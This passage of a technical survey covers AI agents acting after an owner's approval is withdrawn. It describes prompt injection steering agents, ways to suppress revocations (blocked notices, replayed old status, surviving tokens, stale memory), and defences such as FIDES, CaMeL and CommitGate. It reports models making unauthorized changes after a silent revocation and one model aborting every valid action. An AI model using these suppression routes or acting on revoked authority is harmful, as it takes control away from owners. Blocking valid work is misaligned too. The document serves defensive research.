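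GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) covers two flaws in Gemini CLI and rates them 10 out of 10 for severity. In unattended runs, the program automatically trusted the folder it was working in, so malicious settings in a stranger's proposed code change could run code without anyone steering the model. The second flaw was in a mode called "yolo", which ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. A rule that allowed one harmless command in effect allowed any command, but an attacker still had to use prompt injection to steer the model into running a harmful one. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. The advisory reports no actual attack.

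In September 2026, Ars Technica reported a flaw in Muse, Meta's AI assistant. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, abilities that a user had delegated to the assistant remained available through its account token, and an attacker on the same machine could use them later. The flaw is closer to residual authority, but the summary mentions no steered model, and the attacker would use the token directly.

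Salesloft Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, and many customers had allowed it to access their records in Salesforce, a customer database service. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift this access and used them in August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers did not need to steer Drift's model, because the tokens worked without it.

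| Case | Old permission reused? | Steered agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI settings | No, Codex never asked | No |
| Gemini CLI folder trust | No, trust was automatic | No |
| Gemini CLI command list | No, the program ignored the list's limits | Yes, in the attack described |
| Meta's Muse | Yes, through a token | None described |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes, through stolen tokens | No |

None of these cases involves both a steered agent and an old approval, so the evidence for that combination comes from experiments. The Muse and Drift cases show that a lasting permission is also useful to an attacker who never interacts with the model. Protection against prompt injection would not have prevented either case.

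### The convenience and risk of lasting grants

Lasting grants spare users repeated approval prompts and let background runs work while nobody is there to approve, but the actions they cover run without anyone checking them at the time. Zhang and colleagues measured both the convenience and the risk. After one task, Goose no longer prompted for any of the later test actions, while OpenCode still prompted for about 89% of them after 64 tasks. OpenCode's exact rules are safer but save the user little effort. In the same experiments, policies that limit permission to the current task reduced attack success to between 0% and 0.9%, but the user has to approve the same action again when a later task needs it.

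Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the facts that made an approval reasonable and asking again when one of them changes. For the release agent's deployment script, the grant could include a hash of the script, the target server and the project. The agent could then run the same script every night without asking, and would ask the owner again if somebody edited it. This works when the relevant facts are few and easy to check. However, a script may load dozens of libraries that change every week, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which facts a grant needs across different tools. Including every library in the grant would bring back most of the questions, but leaving them out would permit the library attacks in the live tests.

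The harm a mistake could do is therefore a better guide to whether a grant should last than how often the agent asks. A lasting grant to read the public issue tracker exposes little and spares the owner many questions. If the agent has a lasting grant to deploy any build, the owner saves perhaps one click a day, but a single wrong use could release a faulty or malicious program to every customer.

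## How can a revocation be kept from taking effect?

An owner can withdraw an approval or a lasting grant, but the withdrawal protects her only if it stops the effect. *Revocation suppression* means preventing the withdrawal from stopping the effect. It differs from reusing an old grant that nobody revoked, because here the owner has already decided to revoke permission. For example, she withdraws the approval for build 41 at 10:20, but build 41 still goes into production at 10:30.

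This can happen in four ways.

| Case | Example with the release agent | Who can cause it | How it happens by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the notice | The withdrawal never reaches the runtime | Someone who can drop messages on the way | A network fault or a crashed program |
| The action outruns the notice | The deployment starts while the withdrawal is on its way | Someone who can start a run early or delay the notice | The agent works faster than the owner |
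| An old status looks current | The runtime asks about the approval and receives the answer from 10:10 | Someone who can resend old answers or restore old records | A cache or a restored backup |
| Copies of the authority survive | A sub-agent still holds a token it received at 10:15 | Someone whose text leads the agent to delegate, schedule or save something | Ordinary delegation |

An attacker who can only plant text usually has to act before the revocation, while the agent still has authority to pass on. Blocking a revocation notice or resending an old answer requires control over messages or storage, which few outsiders have.

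### Checks that pass when no answer comes

The problem of blocked notices arose in web browsers long before AI agents. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke, for example after someone steals the site's private key. A browser can query the issuer's server to check whether a certificate is still good. For years, most browsers loaded the page anyway if the server didn't respond, a policy called *soft fail*.

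An attacker who has stolen a site's key and can intercept a user's traffic can usually block the status query too. For this reason, Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security at Google, compared a soft-fail check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash in his 2012 post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*. Chrome switched to sending browsers a list of important revoked certificates in advance.

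A runtime has the same weakness if it checks with an approval service about build 41 and deploys when it gets no reply. The check works until someone who wants the deployment interrupts the connection.

### Old answers with valid signatures

Attacks that use old status have a precedent in software updates. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure updates, describes two. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending a computer the same files it already has, so it never detects that a newer version exists. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker sends files older than those the computer already has. Signatures alone don't stop either attack, because the old files are genuine.

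The same attacks work on an approval's status. If an attacker keeps answering the runtime's queries with the signed statement from 10:10, the runtime never receives the withdrawal made at 10:20. If the runtime has already recorded the withdrawal, the attacker has to make it accept the older statement again.

Version numbers prevent a rollback, in which an attacker replays an old statement, because the runtime can refuse any statement older than the latest it has received. They don't prevent a freeze, in which the attacker withholds newer statements. If statements carry an expiry time, a freeze can last only until the latest one received expires. The Update Framework uses both version numbers and expiry times.

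### Why receipt of a revocation is not completion

A revocation notice may arrive and still not stop the agent's calls. In a large system, these calls often pass through *gateways*, components that check each call against a stored copy of the agent's permissions to avoid looking them up every time. A revocation has to reach every gateway that holds a copy.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

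1. The service that issued the permission records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked permission and confirms this.
6. No effect under that permission occurs during a set observation period.

Many systems report that a revocation succeeded somewhere in the first four stages. Liu and colleagues prove that no observer who sees only those stages can know whether it worked, because their records are identical whether every gateway receives the revocation or the last connection to one gateway fails and that gateway lets a call through.

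The test ran on 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways and two receivers, each serving four gateways. A firewall rule cut the second receiver off from its gateways but left all other traffic alone. The receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation, yet its four gateways kept accepting calls. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 test calls took effect after the revocation. A second set of machines gave the same result. No calls took effect after the revocation when the firewall rule was absent or had been removed.

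The share was about 50% because the test cut off half of the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. The sender's records looked normal throughout, and this is the result that carries over to other systems.

An acknowledgement can make the fault harder to repair. In a related test with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, a receiver acknowledged a notice but did not pass it on. Keycloak then treated the notice as delivered rather than pending, so a later request for undelivered notices would not have recovered it.

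Liu and colleagues also ran an agent that could react to refusals, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the last connection failed, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 effects. The agent used an old model, GPT-4.1 mini, and finished few of its tasks, so these counts demonstrate the problem but don't estimate its size in current agents.

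### How long a time-limited grant survives its revocation

A short lifetime limits the harm of a lost revocation notice, because the grant expires even if the notice never arrives. Clock errors can extend that lifetime, up to Santos-Grueiro's bound of τ + 2ε, where τ is the intended lifetime and ε is the maximum error in each clock. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and an error of up to 2 seconds in each clock, the grant can last up to 64 seconds.

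1. The approval service issues the grant at exactly 12:00:00, but its clock is 2 seconds fast and shows 12:00:02. It stamps the grant with an expiry time of 12:01:02.
2. The deployment service's clock is 2 seconds slow. It shows 12:01:02 when the true time is 12:01:04.
3. The deployment service can therefore accept the grant up to 64 seconds after issue.

If the owner revokes the underlying approval one second after the grant is issued, the grant can still authorize the deployment for another 63 seconds. The bound limits this delay, but immediate revocation would require the deployment service to receive notice of the revocation before acting or to coordinate the action with the approval service.

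Shorter grant lifetimes leave less time for misuse but make more legitimate actions fail. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 programs working at once on separate targets. When one process ran all 16, almost no action finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, because the process was slow to send its requests. When each program had its own process, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. So a grant can be very short if it covers only the last step before an effect, but not if it has to last until the next half-hourly run.

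Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies an agent's speed by its credential's lifetime to find how many unauthorized calls can follow a revocation. An agent that makes 100 calls a second with a 60-second credential can make 6,000. Sending the revocation immediately over a connection with a 5-second delay still allows 500 calls.

Parakhin proposes limiting the number of uses instead. An agent with a credential for 50 calls has to ask for a new one after the fiftieth, and the issuer refuses if the agent's access has been revoked. The agent can therefore make at most 50 unauthorized calls after the revocation, however fast it is. Simulations matched these figures exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test a real system.

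The limit applies to each credential, so ten sub-agents with 50 calls each could make 500 calls. A call limit alone also sets no deadline, so an agent that makes one call a day could keep using a revoked 50-call credential for up to 50 days. Even one call after revocation is too many for an action such as the release agent's deployment.

### Revocation just before the action

In Santos-Grueiro's τ-bench runs, the action took effect before the revocation could stop it, and the official scorer gave the unauthorized changes full credit. When the same test included a check at the moment of the change, the check stopped every revoked change in 15 runs across five models, but the official scorer counted all 15 runs as failures. A developer comparing the two designs by benchmark score would therefore choose the one that lets revoked changes through.

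LangChain's approval feature shows a person the call an agent has requested, waits for a decision, and then runs the call. If something the approval depends on changes during the wait, LangChain doesn't check again, and the model doesn't get another turn to react before the call runs. Santos-Grueiro tested five such changes with five models. All 28 calls that reached this point took effect without authority, while none did in matched runs with an added check.

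Queuing an action lengthens the gap between checking the policy and running the action. One of the 17 flaws in the collection of advisories concerned OpenClaw, which could hold an action for another machine to carry out later. If the owner tightened the policy in the meantime, the queued action still ran. The fix checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to that machine. The action runs slightly after that, so the fix shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

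### Telling the agent and enforcing the change

When a revocation reaches the agent, a capable model usually respects it. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 18 tasks in which an agent changed records in local services. The agent's instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on, such as the version of a record.

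In the *silent* condition, the agent received no signal. In the *notice* condition, it received a factual message about the change along with the result of its preparation. In the *status* condition, it had a tool for checking the current state but had to decide to use it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorized change, and the number of status runs in which it used the tool after the owner's change.

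| Model | Silent | Notice | Status | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's interface blocked some runs under its cybersecurity rules. The number of blocked runs varied by task, so the model's figures come from an easier or harder mix of tasks than the other models' figures.

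The silent column doesn't measure disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 silent runs no tool available to the agent could have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but most of the models still made an unauthorized change in more than half of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of the 14 and Gemma in 13.

A stricter comparison confirms that the notice had a large effect. Santos-Grueiro paired silent and notice runs in which a model had behaved identically up to the owner's change. With the notice, unauthorized completions fell from 17 to 0 in GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 pairs and from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34.

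A status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always checked it, while Sonnet checked it in a third of its runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. In the OpenHands release tasks, the instructions named a status command, but after a silent revocation none of the three stronger models used it before their first attempt to publish.

A notice can also come too late for a model that would have obeyed it. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions with a notice, the model had sent the final change together with the preparation, so the notice could not arrive between them. An attacker who can delay the notice can make it arrive too late for a better model as well. Notifying the agent therefore reduces bad attempts, but only a check that can refuse the action protects against an attempt the agent has already made.

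Leaving the decision to the model can also block valid actions. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed models the result of a validity check and asked them to go ahead or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones because it required another check that the test did not allow. Sonnet went ahead in none of the invalid cases and in 22 of the 54 valid ones.

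Enforcement and information work well together because a refusal also informs the agent. In the LangChain tests with the added check, the four larger models first read the current state after each of the 20 refusals. They then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

### When has a revoked permission lost all its effects?

An agent's authority can remain in effect after the agent is stopped. Suppose that by 10:15 the release agent has put the deployment of build 41 in a hosting company's job queue and given a sub-agent its own token. At 10:20 the owner revokes the release agent's token, cancels its task and stops its process. All three steps succeed, but the queue still deploys the build.

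Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of these steps is sufficient.

| Step | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The task's host accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way and jobs passed to others |
| Process stopped | One program has ended | Remote tasks, timers, queues and tokens |
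| Token revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, stored permissions and accepted jobs |

Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (a protocol for communication between agents), treat cancellation as a request and do not guarantee that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang call the original grant a *root*. To know that no further effect can follow from a revoked root, the system has to establish four things:

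1. The issuer has retired the root and will create no new authority under it.
2. Every service that can produce a protected effect has a *fence* in place, which means that it refuses any further request that depends on the retired root.
3. Everything that carried the old authority is accounted for, including tokens, queued jobs, timers and reservations. Each has ended, has a record showing that it took effect before the fence, or has moved to a different grant that is sufficient by itself.
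4. Every handoff between services has a known outcome: the recipient accepted it and accounts for it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.

Handoffs between services need to be tracked separately because a job in transit may be in neither service's queue. For example, while a deployment is passing from the release agent's server to the hosting company, both can correctly report an empty queue, and the deployment will still happen.

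Moving work to another grant can keep a revocation from stopping work that is still authorized. If two teams share a sub-agent and one team withdraws its permission, stopping the sub-agent would also end the other team's legitimate work. But if the sub-agent keeps running without a further check, it might finish the first team's job under the second team's permission. Zhu and Wang therefore let a job continue only after a new authorization decision based on a grant that covers that exact job.

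Their system checks whether the revoked root has lost every way to cause a further effect, and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when evidence is missing, and waiting longer never changes that to "yes". The result is always "unknown" for a service that offers no status query, no fence, no enforced expiry and no reliable record of completion.

In a small set of local tests, a worker program prepared an effect before the researchers intervened. The effect still went through in both trials of cancellation alone and in the only trial of retiring the root without a fence. When the researchers added the fence, the system refused the effect in both trials, and also after a restart and when a second program worked from outdated records.

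The tests involved no outside provider, and the mathematical guarantee depends on a complete list of services and routes. Zhu and Wang state precisely what an owner would have to prove, but they give no evidence that commercial services supply the necessary records. The guarantee also doesn't undo anything that happened before the fence, such as an email already sent.

### Revoked facts that stay in memory

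An agent's memory can hold another copy of a revoked permission. Many memory systems keep a fact after an update and mark it as no longer valid, so people can later see which facts the agent treated as valid and when. The mark helps only if something acts on it when the agent reads the fact.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems. The researchers stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let an agent choose an action. In one scenario, the old policy required one reviewer for a deployment, and the new policy forbade what the old one had allowed. They used nine scenarios and nine models, and ran each combination ten times.

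No system enforced revocation in every case, and the failures took three forms.

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| The system stored both policies and never marked the old one | cognee, langmem and mem0, when they had to detect the change from plain text |
| It marked the old policy but hid the mark from the application | Zep |
| It showed the mark but still returned the old policy | Graphiti by default, and mem0 after a change to one setting |

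The result depends partly on how the revocation enters the system. When it was recorded explicitly, cognee and langmem did not keep the old policy, and mem0 withheld it under its default setting.

On Graphiti and on mem0 with the changed setting, the search ranked the old policy above its replacement in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% and 42.1% of trials, respectively, without any attack. The old policy was the organization's own, so a check on the text's source would have approved it.

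Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the combined rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because the text it received didn't show which policy was outdated. A filter that removed marked records before the model read them reduced the rate to zero across 1,620 trials.

The agent's own notes can defeat that filter. In another test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy, and the researchers stored its decision as a new record. It had no revocation mark, so the filter let it through, and agents on later tasks took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of trials. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, the system usually discarded it, and the rates were 8 to 13%.

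The harm depends on whether the runtime or the model makes the final decision. If the release agent's memory still contains "build 41 approved" after the withdrawal, the model may propose the deployment again. A runtime that checks the current approval store will block it. But if the runtime lets the model decide whether approval exists, the memory in effect becomes the approval store, with all of these faults.

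### Failing closed and the outages it permits

Failing closed means an attacker can't get build 41 deployed by blocking the status query. But blocking the query now stops every deployment, and an ordinary fault can do the same. Browsers long accepted soft fail partly so that a broken status server wouldn't make websites unreachable.

Liu and colleagues compared models of revocation methods, rather than actual products, in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the gateways could not receive revocation information, a rule that checked every request and refused on error blocked a fifth of legitimate use and needed 600 messages per gateway. A method that sent notices directly and recovered missing ones through other routes needed about eight messages per gateway, blocked no legitimate use, and allowed less than one unauthorized call per gateway on average. When half of the notices were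 suppressed, it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the researchers' limit.

Failing closed also works only if the system can detect that evidence is missing. In the firewall experiment, the isolated gateways held stored permissions that looked valid, so a rule to refuse requests when evidence is missing would never have applied. Stored permissions therefore have to expire unless the gateway receives fresh confirmation.

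The longer a confirmation stays valid, the longer an attacker can suppress a revocation, but also the longer an outage the agent can work through. Suppose the release agent's runtime last confirmed the approval at 10:19, and an attacker blocks all later messages. If a confirmation lasts 10 minutes, it expires at 10:29 and the runtime refuses the 10:30 deployment. If it lasts 15 minutes, the deployment goes ahead. The longer period would also have kept the agent working through a harmless 12-minute fault.

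An owner can set different rules for different actions. The release agent can keep reading the public issue tracker during an outage, because a few more minutes of reading expose little. Permission to deploy should fail closed, because a new deployment can usually wait and a wrong one reaches every customer. But a refusal can be harmful if the agent needs to remove a dangerous build or install an urgent security fix. An attacker who knows this could exploit the flaw and then block the status service to keep the fix out. The owner therefore needs a way to authorize urgent removals and fixes that doesn't depend on the connection to that service.

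## Which defences follow from this threat model, and what does each leave open?

A defence can act at four points between an attacker's text and an effect. It can make the model less likely to propose a harmful call, track where the data in a call came from, limit what the agent may do, or check authorization at the commit point. This last check follows most directly from the definition of an unauthorized effect, but it works only if someone has correctly specified what to check.

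### Training and detectors

Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool output. They also add detectors, separate programs or models that search incoming text and proposed tool calls for signs of an attack. Costa and colleagues call such defences probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. The strongest models of 2026 resist most single attempts, but attackers who keep trying still sometimes succeed.

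A tool filter is a simple defence of this kind. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model looks at the user's request and removes the tools that the task doesn't need. When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a tool filter reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. An attack can still use any tool that remains, such as the payment tool that a payment task needs.

Training is also limited because a model can act only on what it reads. If the owner withdraws her approval of build 41 and no notice reaches the agent, even a model that resists every injection may deploy the build. Training also has no effect on malicious code in a plugin, which runs after an ordinary call. Training is most useful for tasks for which nobody can write an exact rule, such as answering customers.

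### Labels that follow the data

For a tool call, Surapani and colleagues distinguish records of who delegated authority to whom from records of where the content behind the call came from. *Information-flow control* enforces rules about the content by attaching labels to data and carrying them over to everything derived from that data.

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result inherits the restrictions on both. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

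Before each call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels. It allows a consequential action only if the content behind it is trusted, and a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. For example, after the release agent reads a stranger's issue, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, so the engine blocks a deployment even if the issue has led the model to request one.

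Applying the rule this strictly would stop most useful work on a shared mailbox. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the owner asks the agent to forward the latest bug report to an engineer, the model can pass the variable to the mail tool without reading the report. The choice of tool and recipient then depends only on the owner's request.

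When a task depends on what the text contains, FIDES uses a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can be restricted to a fixed set of answers. For example, it could read the bug report and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the program crashed. A single such answer is too short to carry an instruction, so the policy may allow the agent to act on it. The stranger can still cause a wrong answer, but controls only that one decision.

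CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes more of the plan in advance. A planning model turns the user's request into a small program that specifies which tools to call and how data passes between them. A quarantined model then extracts values from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this separation protects the plan but not the values in it. If the plan is to email a supplier, a forged document could still provide the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks them against a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic so that plans can be verified before they run, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems.

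### The cost in completed tasks

With label checks on, none of the attacks on FIDES succeeded. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

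The checks lowered the task completion rate, and hiding untrusted text recovered much of that loss in three of the four settings. FIDES's completion rate was still 16 to 46 percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 made fewer mistakes with the variables. Both models are old, so the loss may be smaller with current ones.

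Better models can't recover all the lost tasks. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same problem in reruns of CaMeL. In two trials without policy checks, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. The attacker's text then determined the actions even though the plan was fixed.

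*The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems fail on the same few cases, such as a payment directed by a document, and interprets these failures as a limit of information-flow control in general. A label shows that an account number came from an invoice, but not whether the user wanted to pay whichever account the invoice named.

Reports conflict on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction comparatively modest, which fits the small drop that Tallam reports. In the reruns, however, the share of completed tasks collapsed when policy checks were on, though the checks blocked every attack. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. An owner therefore can't assume that the reduction will be small with her own model and tasks.

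Labels leave some attacks open by design. FIDES may allow untrusted text in the body of a message, so a malicious email can still make a summary misleading or empty. An observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls, even if no secret text leaves the system. Labels also don't show whether an approval is still valid, so the owner's request for build 41 remains trusted data after she withdraws it.

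### Permissions that fit the task

A *task-scoped policy* limits an agent to the actions its current task needs. In their study of leftover approvals, Zhang and colleagues name PAuth and Progent as systems that enforce this kind of least privilege. According to Santos-Grueiro, Progent allows a call only if a single rule permits it in full and no rule forbids it.

Suppose the release agent's task is to sort new issues. A suitable policy would let it read the tracker and add labels, but not send mail or deploy builds. A planted issue could then cause nothing worse than wrong labels. When the task is to deploy build 41, the policy has to permit a deployment, so it should also specify which build and which server.

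The protection depends on how precisely someone can describe the task in advance. In tests by Tong and colleagues, Progent let some of the forced attacks through, although it was not running in its intended setting. A stranger can't influence the policy if a model writes it from the owner's request alone, but if the model has already read the mailbox, a stranger can use an email to ask for broader permissions and make them look necessary.

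A task-scoped permission also has to end with its task. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Lingering Authority*, another paper by Santos-Grueiro, proposes temporary capabilities that the system revokes when the episode that justified them ends. This would prevent the release agent from relying on an old "always allow" decision to run a script that somebody changed three months later.

It is hard to define when a background agent's episode ends. Suppose the owner approves build 41 at 10:05, while the tests are still running. If the episode ends with the current run, the approval expires before the agent can use it. If it ends with the deployment, the approval still applies at 10:30, after the owner has changed her mind. Ending approvals when a task ends prevents their reuse in later tasks, but another defence has to catch changes during the task.

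### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorization* checks everything that makes an effect legitimate at the moment the effect occurs. For the deployment of build 41, five conditions have to hold:

1. **Grant:** a live approval covers this exact deployment.
2. **Premises:** the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the database that the build was approved for.
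3. **Dependencies:** the steps that had to come first have finished, such as the build's tests.
4. **Binding:** the request that the service is about to carry out is the approved one, with the same build and the same server.
5. **Eligibility:** the run that makes the request may still act, because nobody has cancelled or replaced it.

Together, the evidence for these conditions forms a *justification*. The service may act if at least one justification is complete and current, which in logical notation is

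∃ *J* ∀ *s*: *J* satisfies condition *s*.

This means that a single justification *J* satisfies every condition *s*. Reversing the quantifiers gives the weaker rule ∀ *s* ∃ *J*, which allows different justifications to satisfy different conditions. Under that rule, a system could combine a live grant from one approval with a current fact from another.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this mistake with a ticket in a support system. An approver permits a change to the ticket at version 7 (approval 3). Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. An approver permits the change for version 8 (approval 4) but later withdraws approval 4, and nobody withdraws approval 3.

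| Evidence | Grant | Ticket version it was given for | Authorizes the change now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7, out of date | No |
| Approval 4 | Withdrawn | 8, current | No |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Live | 8, current | No, but it passes separate checks |

A system that checks each condition separately finds a live grant and a statement that matches the current version, so it changes the ticket. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but no live approval covers a change to version 8.

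The remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to. The check then rejects the mixture because its parts have different labels. If approval 4 were still live, the check would accept it because it is complete on its own, and the outdated approval 3 would not block it.

This combination has occurred only in constructed tests. None of the 17 advisories in Santos-Grueiro's collection describes it. In one LangChain test, the system applied the mixed approval when the researcher removed the name comparison and rejected it when the researcher restored the comparison.

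### Checking and acting in one step

A correct check can still come too early. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, deals with this as follows.

1. The agent proposes an effect and passes on the identifiers of possible justifications. It can't create or change the evidence itself.
2. Trusted software fetches signed evidence from the services responsible for it, such as the approval service and the ticket service.
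3. CommitGate looks for one complete justification and refuses the request if it finds none.
4. The service that makes the change checks again, in the same indivisible operation as the change, so a withdrawal can't fall between the two.

Tests on a browser, a ticket service and a system of several agents each included four authorized and four unauthorized changes. Without any check, all 12 unauthorized changes went through. Checking the resource separately just before the change still let nine through, while checking it in the same operation as the change let none through. Every design allowed all 12 authorized changes. A service that made all the checks itself was as safe as one with CommitGate in front of it, so the protection doesn't depend on CommitGate.

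The OpenHands tasks show that such a check need not stop legitimate work. When the release service checked only the code repository, the three stronger models published to production in all 12 runs where approval was silently withdrawn. With the full check, no run did so, and all 12 runs with a valid approval published normally. When the agents could see the withdrawal, these models published to the separately approved test environment instead in all 12 runs. Two weaker models published in only 2 of 32 runs across all conditions, so their results are little evidence about the check.

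In the LangChain tests, five models attempted 131 changes to tickets. The check allowed all 62 that had a current approval for the exact change and refused the other 69. Three or four refusals per model occurred because the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read cancelled the approval.

All five models also sent two approved changes in one message. The first change gave the ticket a new version, so the check refused the second. That refusal is right if the approver wanted to see the ticket again after the first change, but unnecessary if she meant to approve both. Checking narrower facts avoids many such refusals. In another test with nine harmless simultaneous changes, tying the evidence to the affected item let all nine authorized actions through, whereas using a counter for the whole service blocked all nine.

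CommitGate added little delay. It took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program making the same decision. It added less than one millisecond on average to the complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds, which also includes reserving the approval in one service and using it in another. Both added delays exclude the time needed for the authorization check itself.

Competition for the same item creates more work. When 16 workers tried to change one item at once, one succeeded and 15 failed because the first change had moved the item to a new version. Those 15 would have to read the item again and obtain new authority, which would be slow if a person had to approve each change.

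### The Sovereign Execution Broker

CommitGate needs a service that can check and act in one operation, but many companies use cloud services they can't modify. For that situation, He and Yu designed the Sovereign Execution Broker, a program that holds the authority to change production systems, while the agents hold none.

A separate admission system decides which proposals deserve a certificate. He and Yu (2026) describe it in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*. It rates the risk of a proposal *C* as a weighted sum,

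R(*C*) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU,

where B is the number of systems affected, P the extra privilege required, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing the change, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. The Greek letters are weights that security engineers set using past incidents. The score and the company's policy determine how much review a proposal needs. In the paper's example, a proposal to open a server's remote login to the whole internet gets the highest risk level, and a validator vetoes it.

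When the agent presents a certificate, the broker makes eight checks.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Signature | The admission system signed the certificate |
| Match | The request has the certified operation, target and parameters |
| Time | The certificate is within its validity period |
| Policy | The certificate's policy version is the current one |
| Revocation | The revocation counter has not advanced since the certificate was issued |
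| Drift | The target is still close enough to the state on which the decision was based |
| Replay | Nobody has used this certificate before |
| Scope | The platform, or a proxy in front of it, can enforce every limit in the certificate |

The scope check covers limits that a cloud platform can't express. For example, the platform may be able to restrict a credential to one firewall but not to one of its ports. The request must then pass through the broker's own proxy, which compares the port with the certificate. If nothing can enforce the limit, the broker refuses the request. If all eight checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential for the action, makes the change and records the result.

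He and Yu measured an added delay of 28.2 milliseconds for changes to Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds for changes to Amazon Web Services (AWS) firewalls. Most of the delay came from reading the target's current state and creating the credential. For AWS, reading the state took 85.3 milliseconds and creating the credential took 46.7, although one passage in the paper gives 105.2 for the credential. Checking the signature and the contents took less than 0.3 milliseconds.

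With the broker, a firewall change takes an estimated 222 milliseconds instead of 85, which hardly matters when an agent makes a few changes an hour. At higher volumes, AWS's limit on how fast it creates credentials held the broker to about 240 requests a second.

These delays can't be compared directly with CommitGate's. He and Yu compared the broker with direct access that made no checks, whereas Santos-Grueiro compared two programs that made the same checks.

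### What the two designs trust

| | Commit-time authorization | Sovereign Execution Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Final check | In the service, in the same operation as the effect | In the broker, before it calls the service |
| Trusted parts | The service, CommitGate, its policy, and the issuers of approvals and other evidence | The broker, the admission system's signing key, the revocation service, the ledger and the platform's access controls |
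| Late withdrawal | Stops the effect if one service holds both the approval and the item | May go unnoticed for about five seconds |
| Main demand on the owner | A service that can check and act together | No production credentials left with any agent |

The broker checks a stored copy of the revocation counter and refreshes that copy every five seconds. In tests, the broker took up to 5.2 seconds after a revocation to start refusing every request. The target can also change between the broker's last check and its call, because these are separate operations. The AWS credential lasts at least 15 minutes. If it leaks, a later revocation doesn't cancel it, but it still works only for the permitted kind of action on the certified target.

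The revocation counter is also global, so advancing it to stop one certificate stops every other certificate still waiting for execution. The proposals for those other certificates all have to go through admission again.

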